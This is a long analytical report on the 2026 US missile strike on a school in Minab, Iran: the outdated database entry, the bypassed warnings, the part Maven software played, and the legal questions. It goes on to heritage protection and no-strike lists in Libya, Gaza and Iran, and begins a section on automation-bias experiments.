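The two versions of the state media figure conflict, probably because the total was confused with the number of children in one of them. The prosecutor listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds to 155, one short of his total.

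The UN mission's September figure seems the best available. It replaced the mission's higher figure from March and is within one of the prosecutor's. According to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the group recorded the victims' names and ages and supplied the documentation behind AP's finding that more than 100 schoolchildren died.

### How a school stayed on file as a naval base

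The school's site was originally part of the Guard's base, and the two still share a block, according to The New York Times (2026). Erfan reports that, after the 2016 fence, the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off appear to have been complete by 2017, and that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The playground markings are much stronger evidence of a school than the pitch, which a naval base might also have.

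In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. This account comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody changed its MIDB entry, which still listed it as a naval facility.

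The analyst noticed the change at the Minab site in 2019 and wrote it down. Somebody only had to copy the note into the database, but nobody did. The Chinese embassy's correct address in Belgrade had also been in a report that nobody copied into a database, though that report was about something else. It is not public whether the analyst also told the office responsible for the Minab entry, or whether copying such notes was anyone's job.

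The school was no secret either. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor.

Reports also blame old imagery. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the pictures that staff used were seven years old. Pictures that old would date from about 2019, after the walls, the separate entrances and the playground had appeared. If these dates are right, the pictures were probably still recent enough to show a school. Staff may have relied on the database for the building's function and used the pictures only to confirm its position.

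Such an image would also have been far older than the 2015 American rules allowed for a collateral damage estimate. Later versions of the rules may differ. If the limit still applied, staff either ignored it or used newer images for the estimate and looked for civilians around the target without checking what the target was.

### The reviews before the strike

The Guard's compound was almost certainly a planned target. Former military leaders told Semafor that it had probably been on a target list that the United States compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers review. A lawyer who sees "naval facility" in a file has no reason to object. The former leaders said the military would have removed the building from the list if the file had identified it as a school.

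By their account, staff would also have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed anything odd, they would commonly ask for computer vision to compare old and new images more closely. It is unclear whether anyone did so at Minab. The weakness of this procedure is that the software can find small changes that people miss, but it is used only after a person has become suspicious.

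A more thorough check, called target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is optional under American doctrine, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before attacking Iran, but it is not known whether the review included formal vetting.

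Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. As a partial explanation, he said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counter-terrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Counter-terrorism units usually watched a few people for a long time, whereas attacking a state means keeping files on thousands of buildings, most of which nobody is watching.

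No one from Central Command's civilian harm team looked at the site before the strike, according to Focus. Cuts had reduced that team to one person.

### Warnings bypassed for "expediency"

The most serious allegation, which CNN reported in July 2026, is that senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings about old target data. CNN's three sources described repeated warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of them told CNN that the commanders approved the strikes for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

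All of these sources are anonymous, and the officers they accuse have not given their side in public. It remains unclear whether the entry for the Minab site carried its own warning or commanders had only a general notice that many Iranian records were old. With a warning on a single entry, staff know which building to check. A notice covering half the target list is evidence of a bigger problem but is easier to dismiss.

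Either kind of warning would have shown commanders only that nobody had checked the data recently, so staff would still have had to re-check the targets. If re-checking a fixed target takes an hour, the 1,000 or so targets of the first day would have taken about 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour working days. Nine people working every day could have finished in two weeks. At ten hours per target, it would have taken about 90 people on the same schedule, which is a lot of analysts but not obviously too many for a campaign of this size. Staff could also have started with buildings in or near towns.

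It is uncertain how much notice the planners had. They may have been unable to check thoroughly in the last days before the attack, but the warnings concerned a defect that had built up over years.

These allegations do not contradict Semafor's sources, who in March blamed the people who compile target lists. Analysts may have failed to update the entry, and commanders may then have ignored a warning about its age. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that month that investigators had not yet established why staff used outdated information or who had failed to verify it.

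### What part AI played

In the first days after the strike, many commentators suspected that a chatbot had chosen the school. They had some grounds for this, since Maven, which has Claude built in, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the military relied on AI.

No public evidence supports the suspicion that a language model helped select the target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded from the available analyses that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in the selection. If the compound had been on a list for decades, nobody would have needed a language model to find it. A model might still have moved it up the ranking or summarised its file without mentioning how old the file was, but no published account reports this.

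Semafor's sources went further and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare thousands of images and search public listings faster than any analyst, so a deeper automated search might well have found the school, but only if somebody had set the software to look. It is also unclear whether the tool containing the 2019 note was one of Maven's data sources.

In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for software, citing officials involved in the unreleased inquiry who listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Staff had used Maven to prepare and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command had expected the system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the entry for Minab. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike is an overstatement, because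 AI was only one item on the officials' list and the bad record came first.

The officials describe an unusual form of automation bias. Some staff apparently took the absence of a warning to mean that the software had checked the record and found nothing wrong. A blank result from a no-strike list causes the same confusion. This mistake also makes it harder to say whether "AI" or "people" caused the strike, since software can work as designed while its users rely on a function it does not have.

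Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a good case about the data, which belonged to the Pentagon. The claim about its software is harder to judge. If nobody promised that Maven would detect stale records, the software did not malfunction. But a supplier and its customer share some responsibility for making sure users know what a system checks, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the training or instructions that Central Command's staff received.

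After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inaccuracies that people missed. Erfan treats this as a near-admission of fault, but it is weak evidence, because a responsible company would improve its product after a disaster no matter who caused it. The addition does suggest that some form of this check was technically possible.

By November, former officials were telling Newsweek that AI systems in the Iran war had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. That fits Bloomberg's account better than either of the simple explanations from March. Maven probably did not choose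 the school, but it let the military prepare a very long target list very quickly, and some of its users thought it was doing a check that nobody was doing.

### Whether the strike broke the law

A strike can violate the law of war without any individual having committed a crime. Amann and Dannenbaum's *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) therefore examines whether the attack broke humanitarian law, while their *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* addresses American accountability.

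A working school is a civilian object, and no American official seems to have argued that this one was a lawful target. The legal argument is about the mistake. The law judges attackers by what they knew or should have known, so a common view is that a force does not violate the rule of distinction if it hits a civilian building through an honest and reasonable error. That view does not cover unreasonable errors, so much depends on whether the force met its duty under Article 57 to verify the target.

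There is strong evidence that more precautions were feasible. The school was a fixed building that appeared in public listings, satellite images showed a playground, and an American analyst had already noticed the change. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council in March that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. CNN's later report about the bypassed warnings strengthens that view.

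A commander could reply that feasibility depends on circumstances and that surprise matters greatly on the first day of a war. The opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and such a chance may not come again. But the United States had chosen when to attack, so its shortage of time was at least partly its own doing. The argument from surprise justifies hitting urgent targets first, and commanders may have wanted to strike the Guard's navy before it could disperse. It does not explain why a building at the edge of a naval compound, which could not move, had to be hit before anyone had checked it.

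The presumption of civilian status might also apply, because a warning that a file is years out of date should create some doubt about what the building is. How much doubt is debatable, since most old records of military bases are probably still correct.

The mistake also distorted the proportionality assessment. Planners who expected only sailors in the building had no reason to wait until the school day ended. If they had known about the school and still wanted to attack the base next door, striking at night would have been an obvious precaution.

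### Whether an honest mistake can be a war crime

In September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts that the Human Rights Council created in 2022, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, Axios). The mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target, according to Rona (2026) in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*.

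"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also worked without American evidence, because the US government did not reply to its three letters. The mission acknowledged that its conclusion did not take account of the Pentagon's internal investigation.

Lawyers who oppose the war have criticised the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's analysis, although it describes the attack on Iran as an act of aggression and American war crimes during the conflict as beyond doubt. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

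The term "indiscriminate" is difficult to apply to the Minab strike. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if, for example, the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one. A Tomahawk is accurate, and the planners seem to have aimed at a particular building they took for a military one. Calling the strike indiscriminate requires arguing that an attacker who does not bother to find out what a building is has not really directed the attack at a military objective. This argument has some appeal, but it stretches a category that normally covers acts such as firing rockets blindly into a city.

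A second American strike that day, on a sports centre in Lamerd, killed at least 22 people, though Central Command denies responsibility for it. Rona writes that the mission found this attack disproportionate and objected to the weapon used, which scatters fragments over a wide area. At Minab, by contrast, the choice of weapon was not the problem, because a more accurate missile would still have hit the school.

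A bigger difficulty is the attacker's state of mind. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, but a mistake of fact excludes guilt if the person therefore lacked the required intent. On this view, someone who attacked the school in the sincere belief that it was a naval building did not commit a war crime. Central Command made a similar argument after the strike on the Kunduz hospital. The court probably has no jurisdiction in any case, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

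Other authorities set a lower threshold. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilfully attacking civilians could include recklessness, which roughly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead regardless, but not ordinary carelessness. If that standard applies, the reported warnings are the most important evidence in the case, because an officer who read them and approved the strike for the sake of speed might have been reckless, while one who never saw them made an honest, perhaps negligent, mistake.

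Even then, a prosecutor would have to show what a particular person knew. The analyst in 2019 knew about the changes at the site but had no part in the decision to strike. The officers who reportedly bypassed the warnings knew that their data were old, but may not have known that the building was a school or that there was a school nearby. The crew that launched the missiles probably knew little more than the coordinates. The American armed forces and intelligence agencies together had all the facts needed to prevent the strike, but there may have been no single person who knew enough to be guilty of a war crime.

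The United States could owe compensation to the families even if every individual acted in good faith, because a government answers for the conduct of its armed forces as a whole. Individuals can also face lesser penalties, as they did after Kunduz, and American military law punishes neglect as dereliction of duty. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, argues that the law of war requires the military to learn from the strike and reform. That seems right, and it does not depend on whether the strike was a crime.

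### The damage assessment that nobody ordered

American damage assessment has three stages. In the first two, analysts establish whether a strike hit its target and what damage it did. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. As of early July 2026, nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

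A US official told CNN that the independent investigation, which the Pentagon had announced in March, was supposed to replace the third stage. The official said the strike clearly called for an inquiry by people who had no part in it, and that the two reviews could not take place at the same time. One of the sources disagreed, saying the military could have done both if it had wanted to.

DIA runs MIDB, so its analysts would have been reviewing an error in their own agency's database. The official's concern about independence is a reasonable argument against letting DIA decide who was at fault, but a poor reason to delay checking whether other entries had the same defect.

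The same source suspected a political motive, saying that leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command did not want a repeat of what happened in 2025. That year, a third-stage DIA assessment found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, which contradicted Trump's public claims. The finding reached the press, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The source had objected to the decision and was inferring the motive, which no document has confirmed.

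Whatever its reason, the delay also affected how well officers could check later targets. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command "locked down" what they learned and allowed only a handful of officers to see it, the sources said. Meanwhile, the bombing continued against thousands more targets. After the first week, commanders knew that an entry for a Guard base could include a school. They should then have raised the standard of checking for every similar target, but officers who could not see the findings were badly placed to meet it.

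### An inquiry that stays unpublished

The first detailed reports of the cause appeared on 11 March, less than two weeks after the strike. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) and reports by other journalists cited people familiar with the investigation. The White House replied that the inquiry was still under way. Asked the same day about the New York Times report, Trump said, "I don't know about that."

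The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. The US official who spoke to CNN said the delay was due to the need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That may be true, but it would also have been a reason to publish a short interim account.

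In July, about two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting of what happened". Lawmakers repeated the demand on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but suggested without evidence that images of missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". He said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

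Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay closed until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. A month after the elections, the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

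## Cultural property in Libya, Gaza and Iran

Armed forces have gone to war without a usable list of monuments, and archaeologists have had to supply one at short notice. Such records should be easier to keep correct than the record of the Minab school, because monuments rarely move or change their function. Monuments, museums and archaeological sites also have their own treaties, which add to the general rules on civilian objects.

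### What the 1954 Convention protects

The main treaty is the 1954 Hague Convention, which had 133 member states by 2019, according to the Antiquities Coalition (2019), a group that campaigns against the looting of antiquities. It protects property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people". This includes monuments, archaeological sites, works of art and important books, as well as the museums and libraries that hold such items and "centres" with a large amount of cultural property, such as an old town. A village shrine may matter a great deal to the people living around it but not meet this standard. NATO avoids some arguments over what qualifies by counting all places of worship as cultural property, as Jux and Parker explain in *Targeting with Due Regard to Cultural Property* (2023).

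Article 4 of the *Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* (United Nations) prohibits states from attacking cultural property or using it, or its immediate surroundings, in ways likely to expose it to damage. The rule applies to defenders as well as attackers, so an army that puts guns in a ruin breaks it even if no one fires at the site. *NATO and Cultural Property* (Rosén, 2017) describes how American snipers in Iraq used a ninth-century spiral minaret in Samarra as a vantage point. Insurgents then attacked the tower and damaged its brickwork.

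States may waive the duty "only in cases where military necessity imperatively requires such a waiver". For most cultural property, the Convention does not explain what makes a necessity imperative or which officer may decide, so a commander could claim a waiver in good faith on fairly weak grounds.

The Convention also created an emblem, a blue-and-white shield that states may put on protected property, though unmarked sites have the same protection. Blue Shield, an international organisation that advises armed forces on heritage, is named after the emblem. Engineers are now working on digital emblems that software could read.

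### The 1999 Second Protocol

States tightened the waiver in 1999. Article 6 of the *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* (1999), in the UK Government's text, allows an attacker to invoke military necessity only if the property has become a military objective through its function and no feasible alternative offers a similar military advantage. An officer who commands at least a battalion normally makes the decision, and the attacker must give an effective warning whenever circumstances permit.

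Suppose an army fixes a military antenna to a medieval tower. Under the 1954 text, a commander could argue that the war effort urgently requires destroying the tower. Under the Protocol, he would also have to consider whether jamming the signal or cutting the power supply would work about as well. If either would, he would not be allowed to bomb the tower.

The Protocol also set up a list of property under "enhanced protection". To qualify, a site must be of the greatest importance for humanity, have adequate protection in national law, and have no military use. The state that controls it must also declare that it will not be used for military purposes. If someone uses the site for military purposes, an attack is lawful only if it is the only feasible way to end that use. The highest operational level of command must order the attack, and the opposing forces must receive a warning and time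 to comply, unless immediate self-defence makes these steps impossible.

These conditions apply to a site's owner as well as to an attacker. Ireland's implementing law, *Protection of Cultural Property in the event of Armed Conflict* (Irish Statute Book, 2017), makes it an offence to attack a site with enhanced protection or to use the site or its surroundings to support military action. According to the Antiquities Coalition, states had made little use of the enhanced protection system by 2019.

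### Which treaties bind whom

| Party | 1954 Convention | First Protocol (1954) | Second Protocol (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, since 2009 | No | No |
| Israel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iran | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Libya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Palestine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The First Protocol mainly concerns cultural objects removed from occupied territory, so it matters little for air strikes. The United States signed the Convention the day it was concluded, but no president sent it to the Senate for approval until 45 years later, according to the White House (1999).

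Iran and Palestine are parties to the Second Protocol, but the two countries that bombed them, the United States and Israel, are not. A party has duties under the Protocol toward a non-party only if the non-party also accepts and applies its rules. Enhanced protection for an Iranian palace therefore places no treaty duty on American or Israeli pilots, and Iranian missile crews have no duties to Israel under the Protocol.

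All of them must still follow the 1954 Convention and the customary rule that forces may attack only military objectives. The main rules they are not bound by are the requirement that there be no feasible alternative to an attack and the rules on who must approve one.

### Why a monument is hard to store as data

An American no-strike entry needs a name, coordinates, an outline and a code for the site's function. Each can be hard to provide for a heritage site. Leptis Magna, a Roman city on the Libyan coast, is so large that in 2011 its staff let shepherds graze flocks there so that someone would notice intruders. Buried remains may extend well beyond the visible ruins, with nothing on the surface to mark where they end. In an old town, an analyst has to either draw one outline that includes every modern shop and car park or create hundreds of entries for individual houses.

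Imagery often does not show why a place matters. Rosén describes a 2016 pilot survey of international military bases in Afghanistan by Elena Leoni, an Italian reserve officer and mapping specialist. Nine bases stood on or right beside archaeological sites, and heavy equipment had badly damaged four of those sites with trenches, pits, roads or other works. If people living on a site could build through it, an analyst looking at a low mound from above will probably not recognise it as a buried town.

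Collections can be moved, so a list of protected buildings may not show where they are. Before the fighting reached them in 2011, staff at the National Museum in Tripoli hid the most interesting objects behind a fake wall, and staff at Leptis Magna put theirs in a storeroom and welded the doors shut. A database that listed only the Leptis museum would have given the wrong location for those objects. In Benghazi, according to NATO, thieves took nearly 8,000 ancient coins from a bank vault. A targeting file would presumably have recorded that building as a bank, not a cultural site.

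Variant spellings of place names also cause errors. The hill near Leptis with a Roman fort appears in English as Ras Almargeb, Ras el-Mergheb and Rasaimergib, and Leptis itself is sometimes spelled Lepcis. A search for one spelling can miss a record under another. Two records of the same site with slightly different coordinates can look like two places, and an analyst who corrects one record may leave the other wrong.

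Experts also disagree about what to include. *Remote-sensing Assessment of Heritage Sites in the Gaza Strip*, by EAMENA, a project that monitors endangered archaeology in the region, covers 524 recorded sites. *Cultural Genocide*, by the Palestinian human rights group Al Mezan, counts about 316. Both could be right, because the total depends on how many old houses and minor remains a researcher counts separately. A military that loaded the shorter list would get no warning about sites that appear only on the longer one.

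Official inventories may also have gaps. In a document on military exercises, Blue Shield (2024) concludes that planners need heritage intelligence beyond the no-strike list and government inventories.

### One point or an outline

Suppose a ruined city is a rectangle measuring 1,000 metres east to west and 600 metres north to south. A planner wants to use a bomb with a hazard radius of 150 metres, and software checks for protected sites within that distance of the aim point. The database could record the city as a point at its centre, a circle enclosing it, or its actual outline. The circle would need a radius of √(500² + 300²), or about 583 metres.

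| Aim point | Single point | Circle | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the city, 300 m east of the centre | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| 50 m outside the eastern edge | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| 250 m outside the northern edge | No conflict | Conflict | No conflict |

With a single point, the software would raise no conflict for a bomb aimed at ruins more than 150 metres from the centre, an area that makes up about 88 percent of the city. The circle flags both dangerous strikes, but also the third, which is too far away to be dangerous. It covers about 1.07 square kilometres, while the city covers only 0.6. Staff who see many false warnings may start to dismiss them.

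The outline gives the right answer in all three cases, but someone has to draw it first. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, asks governments to supply an outline of each World Heritage site at a suitable scale, and another for any buffer zone around it. This helps with the best-known sites, which planners are already the least likely to overlook.

### How archaeologists compiled the Libya lists

In 2011 a rebellion against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya turned into a civil war, and NATO supported the rebels from the air. It carried out more than 9,300 air strikes, according to the Associated Press (2011). Libya has five World Heritage sites and many Greek and Roman ruins along its coast.

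Once it was clear that Western air forces would intervene, Blue Shield set out to list Libya's heritage sites with basic coordinates. It sent the list to the defence ministries concerned a few days before the bombing began, according to *Civil-Military Assessment Mission for Libyan Heritage* (2011), by Blue Shield and IMCuRWG, a working group of military heritage specialists. There was no full list of Libyan museums in print or online, so the International Council of Museums supplied one with coordinates in April.

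Academics and the American branch of Blue Shield gave their data to the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the United States passed it to NATO. UNESCO sent a separate set directly to NATO's secretary general after the alliance had taken over the campaign. NATO's intelligence fusion centre then "checked and trimmed" the data and loaded it into the alliance's targeting system as a no-strike list. Rosén takes this account from an internal 2012 NATO review, which also warned that outsiders might not be able to produce a list in time for the next war.

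Sources differ on who deserves credit for the list. NATO describes Karl von Habsburg of Blue Shield's Austrian committee and the Dutch researcher Joris Kila as instrumental in setting it up. In their own mission report, the two men thank Cori Wegener and the American committee for establishing a list. Several lists went into the final one, so both accounts may be fair. The protection of the country's heritage depended on a few people who happened to have the right contacts.

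### The strike beside the Roman fort

Von Habsburg and Kila travelled to Libya at the end of September 2011 to check the condition of the sites. On the hill at Ras Almargeb, overlooking Leptis Magna and the town of Khums, they found a radar station that precision bombing had "totally destroyed" and a small Roman fort that had "received some damage". Accounts of the strike differ on whether the target was a fixed station or a group of military vehicles carrying radars.

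Hafed Walda, a Libyan archaeologist on the same trip, told a conference that he had so far seen no visible loss at the sites he inspected, including this one, the Associated Press reported. The two statements are probably compatible if the damage was slight.

Heritage specialists often cite the strike as proof that a no-strike list works. It was a careful attack that destroyed the radar, which was a military objective, without destroying the fort, which was not. Gaddafi's forces had broken Article 4 by putting a radar there, because this exposed the fort to damage.

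But no published document shows that the list affected the choice of weapon or aim point. An analyst could have noticed the fort in an ordinary image, and a planner might have used a precise bomb anyway. Rosén looked for evidence of how NATO applied the list across the campaign, including whether it ever caused a dilemma or a change of weapon, and found none.

The wider claim of success is also weaker than it sounds. NATO said the ancient cities of Leptis Magna and Sabratha had survived "unscathed", and quoted Kila's view that the list seemed very effective because the team had found no serious bomb damage. Kila had helped create the list and was judging it after a three-day trip to a handful of places. The mission's own report describes minor gunfire damage at Sabratha, and cracks in the walls of a museum at Leptis that vibrations from nearby bombing may have caused. The museum in Misrata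 was badly damaged, but the team could not reach it and gives no cause.

Rebels, archaeologists and local people also helped protect the sites. Government troops occupied Sabratha from early July to mid-August and set up firing positions among the ruins. The rebels sometimes chose not to shoot back, to spare the site. At Leptis, archaeologists and local people negotiated with the militia to keep it out, and later persuaded some of its members to help guard the perimeter.

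### Verified damage in Gaza

UNESCO has used mostly satellite images to verify damage to at least 150 heritage sites in Gaza since October 2023. They include 115 buildings of historical or artistic interest, 14 religious sites, nine monuments and eight archaeological sites, according to The Siasat Daily's *Ancient mosques, churches and monuments damaged in Gaza war*. Al Mezan used field visits and interviews to document damage or destruction at 226 of its 316 sites, or about 72 percent.

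Satellite images let researchers check places they cannot reach. UNESCO and UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, have used them to check more than 4,000 heritage sites in over 20 countries in three years. But a library gutted by fire can look unharmed from above if its roof is intact, so UNESCO's total of damaged sites is best read as a minimum. The images also seldom show who caused the damage or whether fighters had been using the building.

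The Israeli military said it had struck a Hamas "terror tunnel" at the Omari Mosque in Gaza City but published no evidence, according to Daily Sabah's *Palestinians race to rescue Gaza’s history after Israel’s offensive* (2026). Gaza's religious endowments ministry denied the claim. A UN commission of inquiry said it knew of no evidence of a tunnel shaft at the mosque, and that even a real military target would not have justified so much damage.

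The commission's second point matters most if Israel is right about the tunnel. Under the 1954 Convention, Israel would then need an imperative military necessity, and the harm would still have to be proportionate. If troops could have blocked the tunnel elsewhere along its length, the case for bombing a historic mosque would be very weak. The Second Protocol makes the lack of a feasible alternative an explicit condition, but it does not bind Israel.

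Missing data probably does not explain the strike on the Omari Mosque. The mosque is the best-known historic building in Gaza, and the Israeli military's digital map labelled mosques. It is unclear whether UNESCO sent Israel coordinates for Gaza's heritage sites, as it later did for Iran's. Such coordinates could have helped protect lesser-known houses and archaeological sites. No public source shows that the Gospel, or any other AI system, chose the Omari Mosque or the other damaged sites as targets.

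The India Forum's *UNESCO's Muted Response to Decimation of Gaza's Cultural Sites* (2026) argues that the agency's "cautious generalities" let people treat the destruction as regrettable collateral damage when it could be a crime. UNESCO needs the cooperation of all sides to share data and reach sites, which justifies some caution in its wording, but does not justify failing to ask Israel publicly what military use it had found at each site.

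### Verified damage in Iran

On 2 March 2026, two days after the attack on the Minab school, an air strike hit Arg Square in central Tehran. Debris and the shock wave damaged the nearby Golestan Palace, a World Heritage site, according to ArtDependence's *UNESCO expresses Concern over the Protection of Cultural Heritage Sites* (2026). The Journal's *Damage to historical sites in Iran raises alarm about war's impact* describes video from the following day that showed broken arches, blown-out windows and floors covered in glass from the palace's mirrored ceilings.

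The square lies in the palace's buffer zone, the area around a World Heritage site where governments are supposed to control building and other changes. A buffer zone is a planning tool, so being inside one does not make a military target unlawful to attack. A software warning for targets inside the zone would still be useful, because a check against the palace's own outline might have found nothing within range.

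The standard American damage estimate would also have been a poor guide to the risk. In 2015 it did not account for flying debris, and a palace's ceilings can be destroyed even if its walls survive. The estimate's final figure counts only people, so an empty palace at night adds nothing to it.

UNESCO also verified damage to the Chehel Sotoun palace and the Masjed-e Jameh mosque, both in Isfahan, and to buildings close to prehistoric caves in the Khorramabad Valley. By 11 March, it had counted damage at four of Iran's 29 World Heritage sites, according to Arab News' *UNESCO fears for fate of historical sites during Iran war* (2026). UN News reported that the war had also damaged the White City of Tel Aviv and the ancient city of Tyre in Lebanon.

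In April, though, UNESCO official Krista Pikkat gave lower figures, saying the agency had confirmed damage to five cultural properties in the whole region, only two of them World Heritage sites (UN Geneva's *World Heritage protection during the war in the Middle East* (2026)). She named three Tehran palaces, including Golestan, and a synagogue. It is unclear why the numbers fell. UNESCO may have adopted a stricter standard for "confirmed", or stopped counting damage near a site rather than inside it.

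UNESCO had sent all parties the coordinates of World Heritage sites and sites of national significance. The Journal reports that it did so "ahead of time", but the exact date is not public. It is also not public whether UNESCO sent single points or full outlines.

Nothing published shows what American or Israeli planners did with the data. They may never have loaded it. They may have loaded it as points, so that a strike on the square triggered no warning. Or the software may have warned them, and a commander may have decided that the target was worth the risk to the palace. That decision could have been lawful, depending on what was in the square and whether a smaller weapon would have been enough.

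The Serbian magazine Vreme reported that it was unclear which country had caused the damage and that the Pentagon had not commented. No source shows that AI selected the target in Arg Square. Maven reportedly supported almost all American strikes in Iran, but this strike may have been Israeli.

The Associated Press' *Damage to historical sites in Iran raises alarm about war's impact* (2026) reports that Iran and Lebanon responded to the damage by asking UNESCO to add more of their sites to the enhanced protection list. Listing would not bind the United States or Israel. It might still help, because a commander who hits a site on such a short list will find it harder to claim that nobody knew how important it was.

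### Putting heritage data into targeting software

Little published work seems to address heritage data in AI targeting tools specifically. Most of the relevant work concerns the databases and maps such tools would draw on. The Defense Intelligence Agency had records of more than 100,000 heritage places worldwide by 2016, most of them unclassified, and used them to support targeting decisions against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. By 2017 NATO's mapping staff had designed a heritage layer for the alliance's operational maps. Rosén found that the main difficulty was finding, checking and maintaining the data rather than the software, and that no institution was responsible for that work.

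An American essay, *Preservation of Cultural Heritage in Conflict Zones*, similarly complains that the Pentagon has no formal mechanism for telling commanders what in their area needs protection. This is hard to reconcile with a database of 100,000 places, unless commanders do not routinely see its records. The Kunduz hospital was also listed in a database when it was attacked.

*Endangered Cultural Heritage* (Fay and Calfas, 2017) maps protected and heritage sites around the world for a US Army engineering programme on choosing base locations. The map could prevent the kind of damage that bases did in Afghanistan. *Training, fieldwork and collaboration in a new remote sensing method* (Sheldrick, Buzaian and Mahmoud, 2025) describes workshops in 2023 and 2024 that trained Libyan heritage staff to monitor sites from satellite images. Regular monitoring could help identify outdated heritage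 records in a targeting database, but the project's aim is conservation.

Palantir's Collateral Concern Check could use heritage records without any new AI if someone had entered them in the no-strike list. Image recognition is less promising. Developers could train a model to recognise ruins, but historians would still have to tell them which ones matter.

### Whether lists invite attack

Some specialists worry that publicising heritage also helps enemies choose what to destroy. Rosén points to the Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan, which the Taliban blew up in 2001, the shrines of Timbuktu in Mali, and the Syrian ruins of Palmyra. He argues that the attackers in each case wanted to provoke the outside world. He cites unpublished research which found that Islamic State did not mention Palmyra's ruins in its propaganda until UNESCO and others had voiced alarm about them.

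The timing suggests that the alarm may have caused the destruction, but does not prove it. Islamic State had already smashed other ancient sites and did not need coordinates to find Palmyra. A detailed list is more dangerous for little-known places. Looters could use a file of unguarded archaeological sites as a guide, and a militia that wanted to erase a minority's culture could use a list to find the minority's smaller shrines.

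An army can also exploit a list of protected sites by moving next to them. Jux and Parker write that fighters have hidden in and around cultural sites because they expected NATO not to strike there. Fighters can do this without seeing the list, since a landmark such as a minaret is easy to recognize. This is a reason to check how a site is being used, because coordinates alone cannot show a commander whether a ruin is empty or has a radar beside it.

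Rosén proposes a compromise in which the individual records stay unclassified so that allies can share them quickly, while an independent body, perhaps a research institute, keeps the combined database in secure storage. A custodian could go further and answer queries about single locations without sharing the whole list. Armed forces would probably resist that, because each query would reveal to the custodian where they were considering a strike.

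## Experiments on human reviewers and language models

People who defend AI-assisted targeting usually say that a person checks what the software proposes and that the language models now built into some platforms will respect legal limits. Researchers have tested both safeguards in controlled experiments where, unlike in war, they know the right answer.

### Early experiments with civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

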